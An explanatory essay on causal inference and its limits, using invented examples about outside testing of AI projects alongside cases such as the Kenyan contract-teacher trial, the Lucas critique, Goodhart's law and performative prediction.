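# Causal isolation and the effects of interventions on AI development

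## What does it mean to isolate a cause?

AI development is the work of designing, training, testing and releasing artificial intelligence systems, along with the supply of chips, money and skilled people it depends on. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of it, made or imagined to see what follows. Governments intervene when they restrict chip exports, pass safety laws or fund research. Companies intervene when they pause a training run or give their engineers a new coding tool. Researchers intervene on a much smaller scale when they retrain a model with one ingredient left out.

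Isolating the effect of an intervention means separating what it caused from everything else that changed at the same time. In AI, many things change at once. In the year after a new safety law passes, chips get faster, developers release better models and investors move their money. If serious accidents become rarer that year, the law may have caused all of the decline, some of it or none. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists have built tools for such questions, mostly to study patients, pupils and farm plots. Anyone who wants to judge a claim about the effect of an AI policy needs to know how those tools work and what assumptions they rest on.

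### Potential outcomes

A unit is whatever an intervention acts on, such as a patient, a project, a company or a country. For example, a company might be deciding whether to pay for outside testing, in which independent specialists try to make its model misbehave before release. The company has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of serious incidents involving that model over the following year if the company buys the testing, and Y(0) is the number if it does not. The treatment effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If the company would have two incidents with testing and five without, the effect is −3.

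An effect is always relative to some alternative. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists, Hernán and Robins (2020) point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the comparison, such as 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin. Claims about the effect of outside testing also need a specified comparison, because the effect may be large relative to no testing but small relative to testing by a good in-house team.

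The company either buys the testing or does not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. If it buys the testing, we observe Y(1), and Y(0) becomes a counterfactual, the outcome that the same unit would have had over the same period without the intervention. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. That child cannot spend the same year on the standard programme, so nobody can observe the new programme's effect on that child, however many tests the child takes afterwards.

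Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to substitute another observation for the missing outcome. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the room light up concludes that the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment earlier and would presumably have stayed dark. This reasoning holds if the room does not change by itself and earlier flicks do not affect later results. The conclusion would be much weaker if the light had already been flickering. Laboratory scientists reason in the same way when they prepare two samples so carefully that either can represent the other.

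The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units. The average treatment effect equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and different units can supply information about each of the two averages. Most medical and social research proceeds this way, but an average can hide opposite effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins imagine 20 heart patients, of whom ten would die if all 20 received a transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Holland notes that the average may be irrelevant to someone who cares about one particular unit, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". This is a caveat when the units are patients, but a more serious difficulty when the unit of interest is one company or one country.

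### Confounding

Comparing different units can reliably estimate the average outcomes with and without an intervention only if the units are comparable, and units that choose their own treatment usually are not. A confounder is a factor that influences both which units receive the intervention and the outcome, so it can create the appearance of an effect or hide a real one.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there are 100 AI projects, 50 run by careful teams and 50 by hasty ones. The incident rate is 10% for careful teams and 30% for hasty ones. Outside testing has no effect on these rates, but careful teams like it more, so 40 of them buy it, compared with 10 of the hasty teams.

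| | Projects with testing | Incidents | Projects without testing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Hasty | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 7 (14%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will report that projects with outside testing have little more than half the incident rate of the others. The numbers in that report are correct, but most readers would wrongly conclude from them that outside testing reduced incidents. Holland writes the observed gap as the true effect plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. Here the true effect is zero, and the whole gap of −12 percentage points arises because the adopters were mostly careful teams to begin with.

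Confounding could also make outside testing look harmful, if teams sought it mainly when they feared that their model was dangerous. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, an aspirin regimen halves the risk of death, but the people taking it die one and a half times as often as the people not taking it, because doctors prescribe it to patients with weak hearts.

With the full table, we can compare careful teams with careful teams (10% against 10%) and hasty teams with hasty teams (30% against 30%), and the gap disappears. But this only works if someone recorded which teams were careful. In real companies, carefulness is a mixture of deadlines, staff quality and management habits, and few datasets record it. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, explains that economists worry most about unrecorded differences like this because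 the people they study make deliberate choices and often know more about the likely results than the researcher does. The same is true of a developer deciding whether to let outsiders test its model.

### Random assignment

A randomised controlled trial is a study in which chance decides which units receive the intervention. Suppose we draw the names of 50 of the same 100 projects from a hat, test those and leave the rest alone. On average, each group will have 25 careful and 25 hasty projects. The expected number of incidents in each group is then 2.5 from careful projects and 7.5 from hasty ones, which makes ten, or 20%. The draw removes the 12-point gap without anyone having to know which teams were careful, or even that carefulness mattered.

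Hernán and Robins call groups formed in this way exchangeable. If the research staff treated the wrong half by mistake, the expected result would be the same, because only chance determined who was in each half.

Randomisation equalises the two groups only on average, over an imaginary series of repeated draws. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, complain that researchers and the public often take it to equalise the groups in the trial at hand. In any single draw, the difference in outcomes between the groups equals the average effect plus whatever imbalance chance has left. Suppose that 30 of the careful projects land in the tested group instead of 25. The expected incident rates become 18% in the tested group and 22% in the other, so testing that has no effect appears to prevent four incidents per hundred projects. An imbalance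 at least that large, in either direction, occurs in about 7 of 100 draws.

Deaton and Cartwright stress that randomisation does provide a sound basis for calculating the likely size of the error from chance. Larger trials reduce this error, and with 1,000 projects a 60–40 split of the careful teams would almost never happen. A researcher who can identify the careful teams in advance can draw 25 names from each type, which removes that source of imbalance. Deaton and Cartwright also argue that where scientists know the other causes well enough to control them directly, as they often do in a laboratory, direct control is generally better than randomisation.

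### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram can also show the problem. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable influences the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed much of the theory, which Imbens reviews from an economist's point of view. In the diagram for the invented projects, one arrow runs from carefulness to testing and another from carefulness to incidents. No arrow joins testing to incidents, but the two are associated because carefulness influences both.

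The diagram makes it easier to state a distinction that ordinary language blurs, between seeing a variable take a value and setting it to that value. Someone who sees that a project has bought testing learns something about the team, and should expect a 14% chance of an incident. Someone who sets testing, by ordering a project picked at random to buy it, learns nothing about the team and should expect 20%. Pearl's notation marks the difference with a "do":

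- P(incident | testing) = 14%
- P(incident | do(testing)) = 20%

To represent setting a variable, we delete every arrow that leads into it and leave the rest of the diagram unchanged. Without the arrow from carefulness to testing, carefulness can no longer produce an association between testing and incidents. Choosing at random which projects are tested removes the same influences in practice. If random choice is impossible but the confounder is recorded, we can calculate the incident rate instead. We take the rate among tested projects of each type and weight it by that type's share of all projects, which gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The same calculation for projects without testing also gives 20%.

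Policy questions are nearly always about setting a variable. In the invented world, making outside testing compulsory would not change the incident rate among the former non-adopters, though a minister who had read the figures of 14% and 26% might expect it to fall by 12 points.

Pearl's methods depend on having the right arrows in the diagram, and Imbens argues that finding those arrows is harder than applying the methods. It is easy to think of reasons why one thing might influence another, but much harder to persuade a sceptical audience that it doesn't. He thinks this difficulty is worst in the social sciences, where effects that could exist usually do. We know there is no arrow from testing to incidents in this example only because the example is invented.

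### What a simple trial assumes

Even perfectly random assignment isolates a cause only if other conditions also hold. Hernán and Robins describe the ideal trial that meets all of them as unrealistic but useful for explaining the concepts. Each condition is easy to violate in AI development.

The treatment must come in one version, or in versions that have the same effect. In the textbook's example, Zeus survives his transplant if one surgeon operates and dies if another does, so the effect of "a transplant" on Zeus is undefined. Similarly, "outside testing" might mean an afternoon with a checklist or three months with full access to the model. If a trial mixes the two, it estimates the effect of that particular mixture.

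A comparison isolates a cause only if one unit's treatment doesn't change another unit's outcome. If testers publish a flaw they find in one project and untested projects fix it too, comparing the two groups understates the effect of testing. Statisticians call this interference, or spillover, and it is a persistent problem among companies that watch each other closely.

Projects must also do what the draw assigns them. Suppose 15 of the 25 hasty projects assigned to testing quietly skip it. An analyst who compares the tested projects with the untested ones will find rates of about 16% and 22%, a gap produced entirely by the hasty teams' refusal. Comparing the groups as the draw formed them avoids this error, but it measures the effect of telling projects to test, which differs slightly from the effect of testing.

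Finally, participants must not drop out for reasons connected with both the treatment and the outcome. If five of the ten tested projects that had incidents stop answering the researchers' emails, the tested group will show 5 incidents in 45 projects, or 11%, against 20% in the other group. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the units observed and those left out.

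Deaton and Cartwright qualify their whole account with a more general requirement that, after random assignment, the other causes of the outcome must not change along with the treatment. In a drug trial, researchers can guard against such changes by giving untreated patients a placebo, so that patients don't know which group they are in. But a company knows whether outsiders are testing its model, and it may relax its own checks if they are.

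### Models, companies and industries

How serious these problems are depends heavily on the level at which someone intervenes.

At the level of the model, the unit is a training run or a copy of a finished system. A researcher can change one component, hold the code and data fixed, and start both versions from the same saved file. Two copies of one file are about as alike as any two units in science, so Holland's stand-in reasoning works well. Researchers can also do thousands of small training runs, although the largest runs cost so much that developers are reluctant to repeat one just for comparison.

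At the level of the team or company, the unit of random assignment depends on what the intervention affects. A firm with thousands of engineers can give an AI tool to a random half of them, but a safety policy or a pause covers the whole firm, so the firm is the unit. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and random assignment does little good with so few. Suppose two of four companies are careful and two are hasty, and two of the four are drawn at random for outside testing. Two of the six possible pairs consist of companies of the same kind, so in one draw out of three the effects of testing and carefulness can't be separated. Four companies will also rarely have enough serious incidents in a year to compare rates.

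When the units are industries or states, they are fewer still and less alike. Countries with substantial AI industries differ in size, wealth, law and access to chips, and each adopts its policies for its own reasons. Some interventions, such as a restriction on the global trade in advanced chips, affect every country to some degree, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison. Holland's averaging solution needs a large population, and there isn't one here. The analyst has to find a stand-in for the missing outcome, perhaps the same country a few years earlier or a forecast of how it would have developed without the policy. With either one, the analyst assumes that the stand-in shows what would have happened without the policy, but AI changes so fast that even last year is a poor guide to that.

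## How far can a social system be studied like a laboratory?

Philosophers worried about the lack of a good comparison country long before the AI industry existed. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill set out what he called the method of difference, the rule behind many laboratory experiments. If two cases are alike in every circumstance but one, and an event happens in only one of them, then the circumstance in which they differ is the cause of the event, its effect, or an indispensable part of its cause. A chemist can follow this rule by preparing two identical samples and heating only one.

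Mill asked whether the method could settle a political question of his day, whether a country grows richer by taxing imports. The comparison would need two nations with the same land, people, customs and laws, except that only one taxed imports. Mill thought no such pair could exist, because countries adopt their trade laws as a result of their interests, opinions and history, so two nations alike in everything else would also have the same trade law. Today we would call this confounding. He added that deliberate experiments on nations would do little better, because nobody could record all the relevant facts, and some of them would change before the result was known.

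He preferred to reason from individual causes. A political economist works out what each cause would do alone, combines the results and checks them against history. This method produces statements of tendency, such as that a tax on bread tends to raise its price, even in a year when a good harvest lowers it. On this view, a small experiment may help to establish a tendency, but a government can't use it to predict the net result of a large reform, because other causes will also be acting.

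### Closing a system, or assuming it closed

In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar built a general theory on this kind of doubt. He called a system closed if one type of event in it is always accompanied by another. This requires that outside influences be absent or constant, and that the things inside keep responding in the same way. Astronomers find systems that are nearly closed, but other scientists usually have to build them. In an open system, many mechanisms act at once, and regular sequences are rare. Gravity pulls on a falling leaf as steadily as on a lead ball in a vacuum, yet the leaf's path follows no simple rule. Bhaskar concluded that a scientific law describes what a mechanism tends to do, even when other influences hide the result.

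In *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), Roy Bhaskar argued that social systems are never closed and that nobody can close them artificially. He concluded that social scientists cannot run decisive experiments and should judge theories by how well they explain events rather than how well they predict them. If Bhaskar is right, a successful policy trial is evidence that some mechanism exists, but a poor basis for forecasting the effects of a national version.

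This argument applies only partly to randomised trials. Random assignment can isolate an average effect in an open system without shutting out other influences, but it doesn't help predict the effect in another place or year, when those influences may be different.

In *On the Method of Isolation in Economics* (1992), the philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki distinguished material isolation, in which an experimenter physically shields a few factors from everything else, from theoretical isolation, in which a theorist excludes everything else by assumption. He often uses the example of the "isolated state" imagined by the nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a single town in the middle of an evenly fertile plain with no rivers and no foreign trade. Transport costs then determine what farmers grow where, with milk and vegetables produced near the town and grazing at the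 edge. No such place exists, but Mäki argues that the model may still be true about the one influence it isolates.

In theoretical isolation, a researcher can exclude any disturbance by adding an assumption. An experimenter may be unable to exclude the same disturbance, but the experiment can produce a surprising result. People who forecast the effects of a large reform mostly rely on theoretical isolation, and small trials can help them by testing a single assumption, such as how strongly firms respond to a subsidy.

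James Woodward's account of causation does not require a closed system. *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. Woodward requires the intervention to change X, to affect Y only through X, and to be unrelated to the other causes of Y. Randomly choosing which AI projects get outside testing comes close to meeting these conditions, unless the companies whose projects are chosen also relax their own checks.

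The relation must also be invariant, meaning that it holds under some range of interventions, though the range may be narrow. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force is great enough to damage it. The rule is still causal, and engineers can use it as long as they know the limit. Policymakers likewise need to find out how far a relation holds. A subsidy that raises safety spending when 50 firms receive it may do nothing when 5,000 firms compete for the same few specialists. Small trials provide good evidence about reforms within the range tested and little about reforms outside it. The Lucas critique in economics concerns relations that fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

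### Supporting factors

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) applies these ideas to policy trials. It distinguishes the claim that a policy worked somewhere from the claim that it will work here. A good trial supports the first claim, but the second requires knowledge that the trial doesn't supply, especially about supporting factors, the other conditions a cause needs to have its effect. For example, a television left on overnight can burn a house down only if other conditions are present, such as faulty wiring and flammable material.

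Cartwright and Hardie's best-known case is class size. A randomised trial in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. The trial was small enough that schools could find good teachers and spare rooms. California cut class sizes statewide from 1996 and saw much less benefit. Its schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, and they hired many teachers who were not fully qualified.

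Suppose outside testing prevents 20 incidents per 100 projects if a company has engineers free to fix what the testers find, and none otherwise. If 80% of the companies in a trial have such engineers, the average effect is 0.8 × 20, or 16 incidents prevented per 100 projects. If only 25% of companies in the whole industry have them, compulsory testing would prevent 5 per 100. The trial's estimate would be correct for the companies in it, but a minister who applied it to the whole industry would overestimate the effect.

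Researchers can make this correction themselves by estimating the effect for each type of company and reweighting the results to match the new population. According to Deaton and Cartwright, they must know which supporting factors matter, have data on those factors in both populations, and have reason to think that the same causal process operates in both. Researchers don't need this kind of knowledge to estimate an effect in a trial, but they do need it to apply the estimate elsewhere.

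Evidence on conditional cash transfers, payments to poor families who send their children to school or to clinics, shows that the direction of an effect may carry over to a new setting when its size does not. Deaton and Cartwright cite a collection of 29 estimates of the effect on school attendance across countries. The estimates range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and all but four are positive. A government could reasonably expect such payments to help, because most families want money, most don't object to schooling, and many countries have schools within reach. But it could not assume the effect would be the same size as in a trial elsewhere, and the payments won't raise attendance where there are no schools.

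External validity usually means that an effect found in one setting holds in another. Deaton and Cartwright think that demanding it expects too much of a trial and undervalues what the trial can do. A single trial can refute a general theory, or prove that a treatment can work, even if nobody sees the same result again. They want researchers to combine trials with theory and other methods in a cumulative programme to find out "why things work".

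### How advocates of trials reply

Many economists who run trials accept much of this and have responded by running more trials of different kinds. One approach is to repeat a trial in several places. In 2015, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported trials of one anti-poverty package in six countries, with more than 10,000 participants. Very poor households received an asset such as livestock, along with training, coaching and temporary support, and on average they were still better off a year after the programme ended. A result found across six countries is less likely to depend on conditions particular to one of them.

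Deaton and Cartwright argue that repeated success is a weak guide to what will happen next unless we understand its cause. They borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that expects the farmer to bring food because he has done so every morning, until he wrings its neck at Christmas. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have misled the chicken just as badly.

Researchers can also randomise at the scale of the policy. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2016) studied new payment cards for welfare recipients in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Officials ran the system, and each subdistrict was large enough to contain many of the knock-on effects that a village pilot would miss. Few governments agree to such experiments, and a policy that applies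 to a whole country at once can't be randomised within it.

Researchers can also test the mechanism behind a policy instead of the policy itself. "Broken windows" policing, for example, rests on the theory that visible minor disorder invites serious crime. Jens Ludwig, Jeffrey Kling and Sendhil Mullainathan (2011) suggest that a researcher could test this theory by buying some used cars, smashing the windows of half of them, parking them in randomly chosen neighbourhoods and seeing whether serious crime rises. If it doesn't, a city has less reason to pay for the policing strategy. If it does, the city still has to find out whether its police can reduce disorder, and at what cost.

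### The Kenyan contract teachers

A study in Kenya directly tested whether a successful contract-teacher programme still works under different management. Contract teachers are extra teachers whom schools hire for a fixed term, which gives them a reason to work hard if they want their contracts renewed. Earlier trials in Western Kenya and India had found that they raised primary pupils' test scores, and the Kenyan government was planning to hire 18,000 of them.

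Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues ran a randomised trial within this national reform, reported in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). The trial covered 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces in 2010 and 2011, according to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs and promotes such trials. The researchers randomly assigned 64 schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to receive one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to receive none.

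Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. The effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero, although the contracts were identical. Bold and colleagues found that observable differences between the two sets of teachers explained little of the gap. An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Up What Works*, attributes the gap to problems in carrying out the programme and to political reactions to the national expansion. The teachers' union fought the plan, and the government moved towards giving contract teachers permanent jobs, which matters because a fixed term gives little incentive to a teacher who expects to be kept on.

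Both sides can cite this result. In Cartwright's terms, an employer who intends to stick to the contract is a supporting factor, which the earlier trials had but nobody listed. The charity's schools also show that the programme could still work across the whole country, so geography was not the obstacle. Advocates of trials can point out that a randomised comparison was needed to establish that the employer made the difference. Nobody could have learned from the small trials that a national programme would provoke organised opposition, because those trials gave a union little to oppose. Similarly, an AI safety measure that works when a willing company pilots it with its own staff may not work when a regulator imposes it on unwilling companies.

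### Do small reforms last?

Kenya is one case, but Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, makes a much broader claim about criminal justice. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), she argues that most reforms tested by randomised trial have little or no lasting effect, and that the occasional successes usually fail when repeated elsewhere.

Stevenson's first piece of evidence is a survey of 122 trials from the previous half-century, each with at least 100 participants and a measure of offending. They tested counselling, job training, boot camps, intensive probation and other programmes. The estimated effect was in the desired direction in 77 trials (63%), but only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant benefit. Many trials were probably too small to detect a modest effect. Stevenson replies that if the programmes had useful benefits, and each trial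 had only a 40% chance of detecting them, about 40% of the trials should still have found a benefit.

That calculation is evidence against nearly every programme working, but many could still work. If three programmes in five worked, and each trial of a working programme had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, 24% of trials would report one. If no programme worked, chance would produce only about three significant benefits in 122 trials, though selective publication would raise the share among published trials.

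The failed replications are stronger evidence. In Minneapolis, a trial found that arresting suspects after domestic violence calls reduced repeat incidents, and many places adopted mandatory arrest. Only one of six follow-up trials found a significant benefit. In Hawaii, the HOPE programme punished every probation violation with a short, immediate jail stay, and a trial reported large falls in drug use and time behind bars. Within a few years at least 160 places had adopted similar schemes, but trials at five further sites found no detectable improvement. A Chicago programme that taught teenagers to slow down before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50% at first but had almost no effect on later groups. The researchers suspected that the counsellors' quality had fallen as the programme grew.

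Stevenson describes the pattern in terms of stabilisers, social and economic forces that return people to the path they were already on. She compares them to the sides of a bowl, where an orange pushed upward rolls back down when released. A former prisoner may get a subsidised job for six months and then face the same employers who refused to hire him before. Cascades, in which a small push starts a chain of lasting improvements, seem to be rare. Stevenson says these terms restate her finding more abstractly and do not explain it, so no one can use them to predict which reforms will fade.

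Her claim doesn't cover medicine, direct effects such as feeding hungry people, or reforms that change many parts of a system at once. A disappointing record for small reforms is therefore no evidence that a systemic one would fail. But she thinks nobody can pilot a systemic reform, so its supporters have to rely on contested theory and analogy.

Critics have mostly disputed the lesson Stevenson draws from the record rather than the record itself. *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, one of a set of replies published in the online urban policy journal Vital City, accepts that most attempts at reform fail, as most new businesses do, but asks why a reform must transform lives to count as a success. Police patrols at crime hot spots, better street lighting and summer jobs for teenagers have all reduced crime in trials, and improvements of 5% or 10% can add up. Stevenson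 reports most of these successes herself. She objects to gradual reform on the grounds that a trial too small to detect a slight gain would also miss a slight loss, so a series of small steps could make things worse. That is a fair objection to unmeasured steps, but dozens of trials of hot-spot policing have found a small, statistically significant benefit on average.

Another reply, *What Is 'Gold Standard' Evidence, Anyway?*, recommends that where trials are impossible, researchers use differences that arise by chance, such as when similar cases go to strict or lenient judges. Stevenson doubts that these methods can show much more than trials can. Two similar defendants may receive sentences of twelve months and four months because they were assigned different judges, but this kind of chance doesn't send one to prison for five years and leave the other with no contact with the courts.

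Pyle (2023) argues in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World* that if researchers choose programmes more or less at random, the record of failures refutes the belief that half of all possible reforms have large, lasting effects. It is much weaker evidence against the belief that one in a hundred does, because 122 randomly chosen trials would then miss every such reform about 29% of the time. The record is more discouraging if researchers are good at picking the most promising ideas, but Pyle sees little proof that they are. He notes that removing lead paint from old houses looks promising and costs about as much as programmes that researchers have tested, yet there is hardly any evidence from trials on whether it reduces crime.

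Pyle also points out that trials have tested only modest pushes on the orange, and that a hard enough push might carry it over the rim to rest somewhere new. More money, better data and more cooperative officials would let researchers test harder pushes, but he suspects that none of these can remove one limit. A treatment strong enough to move people to a new way of life may also change the surroundings of everyone near them, including the comparison group, and this interference would spoil the comparison.

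## What changes when people respond to the intervention itself?

The Kenyan contract-teacher programme ran into trouble partly because a union and a government reacted to its expansion. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas made a general argument about such reactions, now known as the Lucas critique. Governments forecast the effects of their policies using large sets of equations fitted to past data, such as how much households spend out of each extra dollar of income. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarise decisions people made under the policies of the time. A new policy gives people reason to decide differently, so the equations that describe their decisions change too.

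The best-known case is the Phillips curve. For decades, unemployment tended to be low in years when inflation was high. This relation depended partly on workers and firms expecting prices to rise slowly, so a government could not use permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment low. Once workers and firms expect faster inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. In the 1970s, Britain and the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

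The idea predates Lucas. In 1938, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch urged his colleagues to look for "autonomous" relations, which continue to hold when other parts of the economy change. His student Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the point in 1944 with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find an accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the top speed. That relation fails on a hill, or after a mechanic alters the engine, but the physical laws governing the engine's parts still hold. In Woodward's terms, the relation between pressure and speed is invariant under changes in pressure but not under changes to the engine. Lucas argued that a new economic policy often changes both a variable, like the pressure, and the system that connects it to the outcome, like the engine.

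### The argument in symbols

Let r be the rule in force, x the quantity that the policy changes, b people's behaviour and Y the outcome. Behaviour depends on the rule, and the outcome depends on both x and behaviour:

- b = g(r)
- Y = f(x, b)

A researcher who collects data under an old rule r₀ can learn how Y varies with x while behaviour stays at g(r₀). If a new rule r₁ sets x to x₁, the outcome will be f(x₁, g(r₁)). A forecaster who puts x₁ into the old relation calculates f(x₁, g(r₀)) instead. More data from the old period won't reduce this error, and neither will a randomised trial run under r₀, because behaviour in both is still g(r₀).

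Suppose each extra month of testing cuts a developer's incidents by 30%, as careful trials have shown. Developers already test each model voluntarily for two months. A new law requires one more month, with outside testers, and the minister forecasts a 30% fall in incidents. But developers respond by cutting their own testing from 2 months to 1.4, so total testing rises by only 0.4 months. Since each extra month multiplies incidents by 0.7, an extra 0.4 months multiplies them by 0.7 to the power 0.4, or about 0.87, and incidents fall by about 13%.

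The causal estimate was right and the policy forecast was wrong. The minister had the correct f but assumed that voluntary testing would stay at two months. The size of the mistake depends on how much voluntary testing the law displaces:

| Voluntary testing dropped (months) | Net increase in testing (months) | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −30% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −22% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −13% |
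| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | +7% |

A company might drop more than a month if it thought the outside testers were better than they are.

Trials can capture some of this displacement, but only if the companies in them face the same incentives as they would under the law. A company in a six-month trial will probably keep its own testers because it will need them when the trial ends, whereas under a permanent law it can let them go.

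Small changes in policy may avoid this problem for a while. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers central banks that use past data to compare possible paths for interest rates. If a bank keeps surprising people in the same direction, they eventually notice and revise their beliefs about future policy, and the old estimates stop describing how they respond. But the paper also cites an argument by the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the public would take a long time to detect some modest changes. That argument fits a quarter-point change in interest rates much better than an AI law that affects a handful of companies, since those companies have probably all lobbied over the draft and already know what it would change.

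### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Governments often can't directly control the thing they care about, so they set a target for something that has moved with it in the past. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. The Bank had hoped to manage the money supply using a previously stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but the relation soon broke down.

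The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more a decision depends on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more the indicator will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where a company paid according to pupils' test results taught them the answers to test questions.

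A target can also fail without any cheating. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates includes a causal variant, in which someone acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Tall people are more likely to play basketball, but taking up basketball won't make a child taller. In AI, suppose that developers with large safety teams have fewer incidents and also publish longer safety reports. A law requiring longer reports would then lengthen the reports without changing the incident rate.

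Team size is a confounder here, so a minister with the right causal diagram could foresee this failure without predicting how companies would respond. Under the testing law, more testing does reduce incidents, but even a minister with a correct diagram of testing and incidents would have made the wrong forecast by ignoring the companies' reaction.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can be an intervention too. A bank that judges a borrower to be risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence their own targets. The influence can also make a prediction less accurate. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), an app predicts that a route will be the fastest, and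 so many drivers take it that it becomes congested.

In the formal theory, θ is a prediction rule and D(θ) is the population that results from using it. A rule is stable if no other rule would have a smaller average error on the population that this rule produces. It is optimal if no other rule would have a smaller average error when each rule is measured on the population it produces. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal rules can differ.

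Their calculation also works for start-ups. Suppose half of start-ups are strong and half are weak, and that without forecasts, 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones would survive the year. Investors read the forecasts and act on them, which raises a start-up's chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points for each point its forecast is above 50%, and lowers it by 0.2 points for each point below.

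A forecaster publishes a 70% survival forecast for strong start-ups, and 74% survive. If she corrects the forecast to 74%, then 74.8% survive. Further corrections bring her to the stable prediction of 75%, at which exactly 75% survive and she has no reason to change the forecast again.

The optimal prediction for strong start-ups, the one with the lowest average squared error, is about 83%. With that forecast, only about 77% survive, so it is consistently too high. Its error is still slightly lower than the stable prediction's (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerated forecasts make companies' fates more certain and therefore easier to predict. The forecast is optimal only in accuracy. The same rule gives weak start-ups a 17% chance of survival and lowers their actual survival rate to 23%.

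Forecasters usually look for stable predictions by retraining on new data, as this one did. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the population doesn't react too strongly to the predictions and if the measure of error is smooth and sufficiently curved. If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle. They also show that stable and optimal predictions are close together under similar conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where the stable prediction is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. Finding the optimal prediction is harder, and according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) it requires much stricter conditions.

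*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data a stable prediction produces can't refute the claim that it is the best prediction. A bank that charges one group of borrowers high rates may see the defaults it expected and conclude that the rates were justified. To find out how much the rates contributed to the defaults, it would have to offer some of those borrowers a lower rate.

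Perdomo and colleagues treat the choice of a prediction rule as an intervention in Pearl's sense, and D(θ) as its result. They assume that the same rule would produce the same population whenever someone used it. If investors stop trusting the forecaster, the 0.2 in the start-up example changes, and so do the stable and optimal predictions.

### What makes something an agent

Some things respond to interventions and others don't, and a researcher would like to know which before choosing a method. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug designed for it, but the rock won't change if a plumber widens the pipe. A firm that has set the most profitable price for its product will change it if the firm learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent, roughly,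 as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 90%, and otherwise in the left-hand one. An ordinary causal diagram has three nodes, for the mouse's choice, its position and its reward. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a second node, called a mechanism node, for whatever determines how it comes about. The result is a mechanised causal graph:

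| Node | What it stands for | Its arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether the mouse tries to go left or right | Position |
| Position | The square where it ends up | Reward |
| Reward | Whether it gets the cheese | Nothing |
| Decision rule | How the mouse chooses | Choice |
| Ice | A 75% chance of moving in the chosen direction | Position, decision rule |
| Cheese placement | A 90% chance that the cheese is on the right | Reward, decision rule |

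The mouse is an agent because its graph has arrows into the decision rule, which a rock's graph lacks. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. If experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will switch to trying to go left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice made the mouse slip three times out of four.

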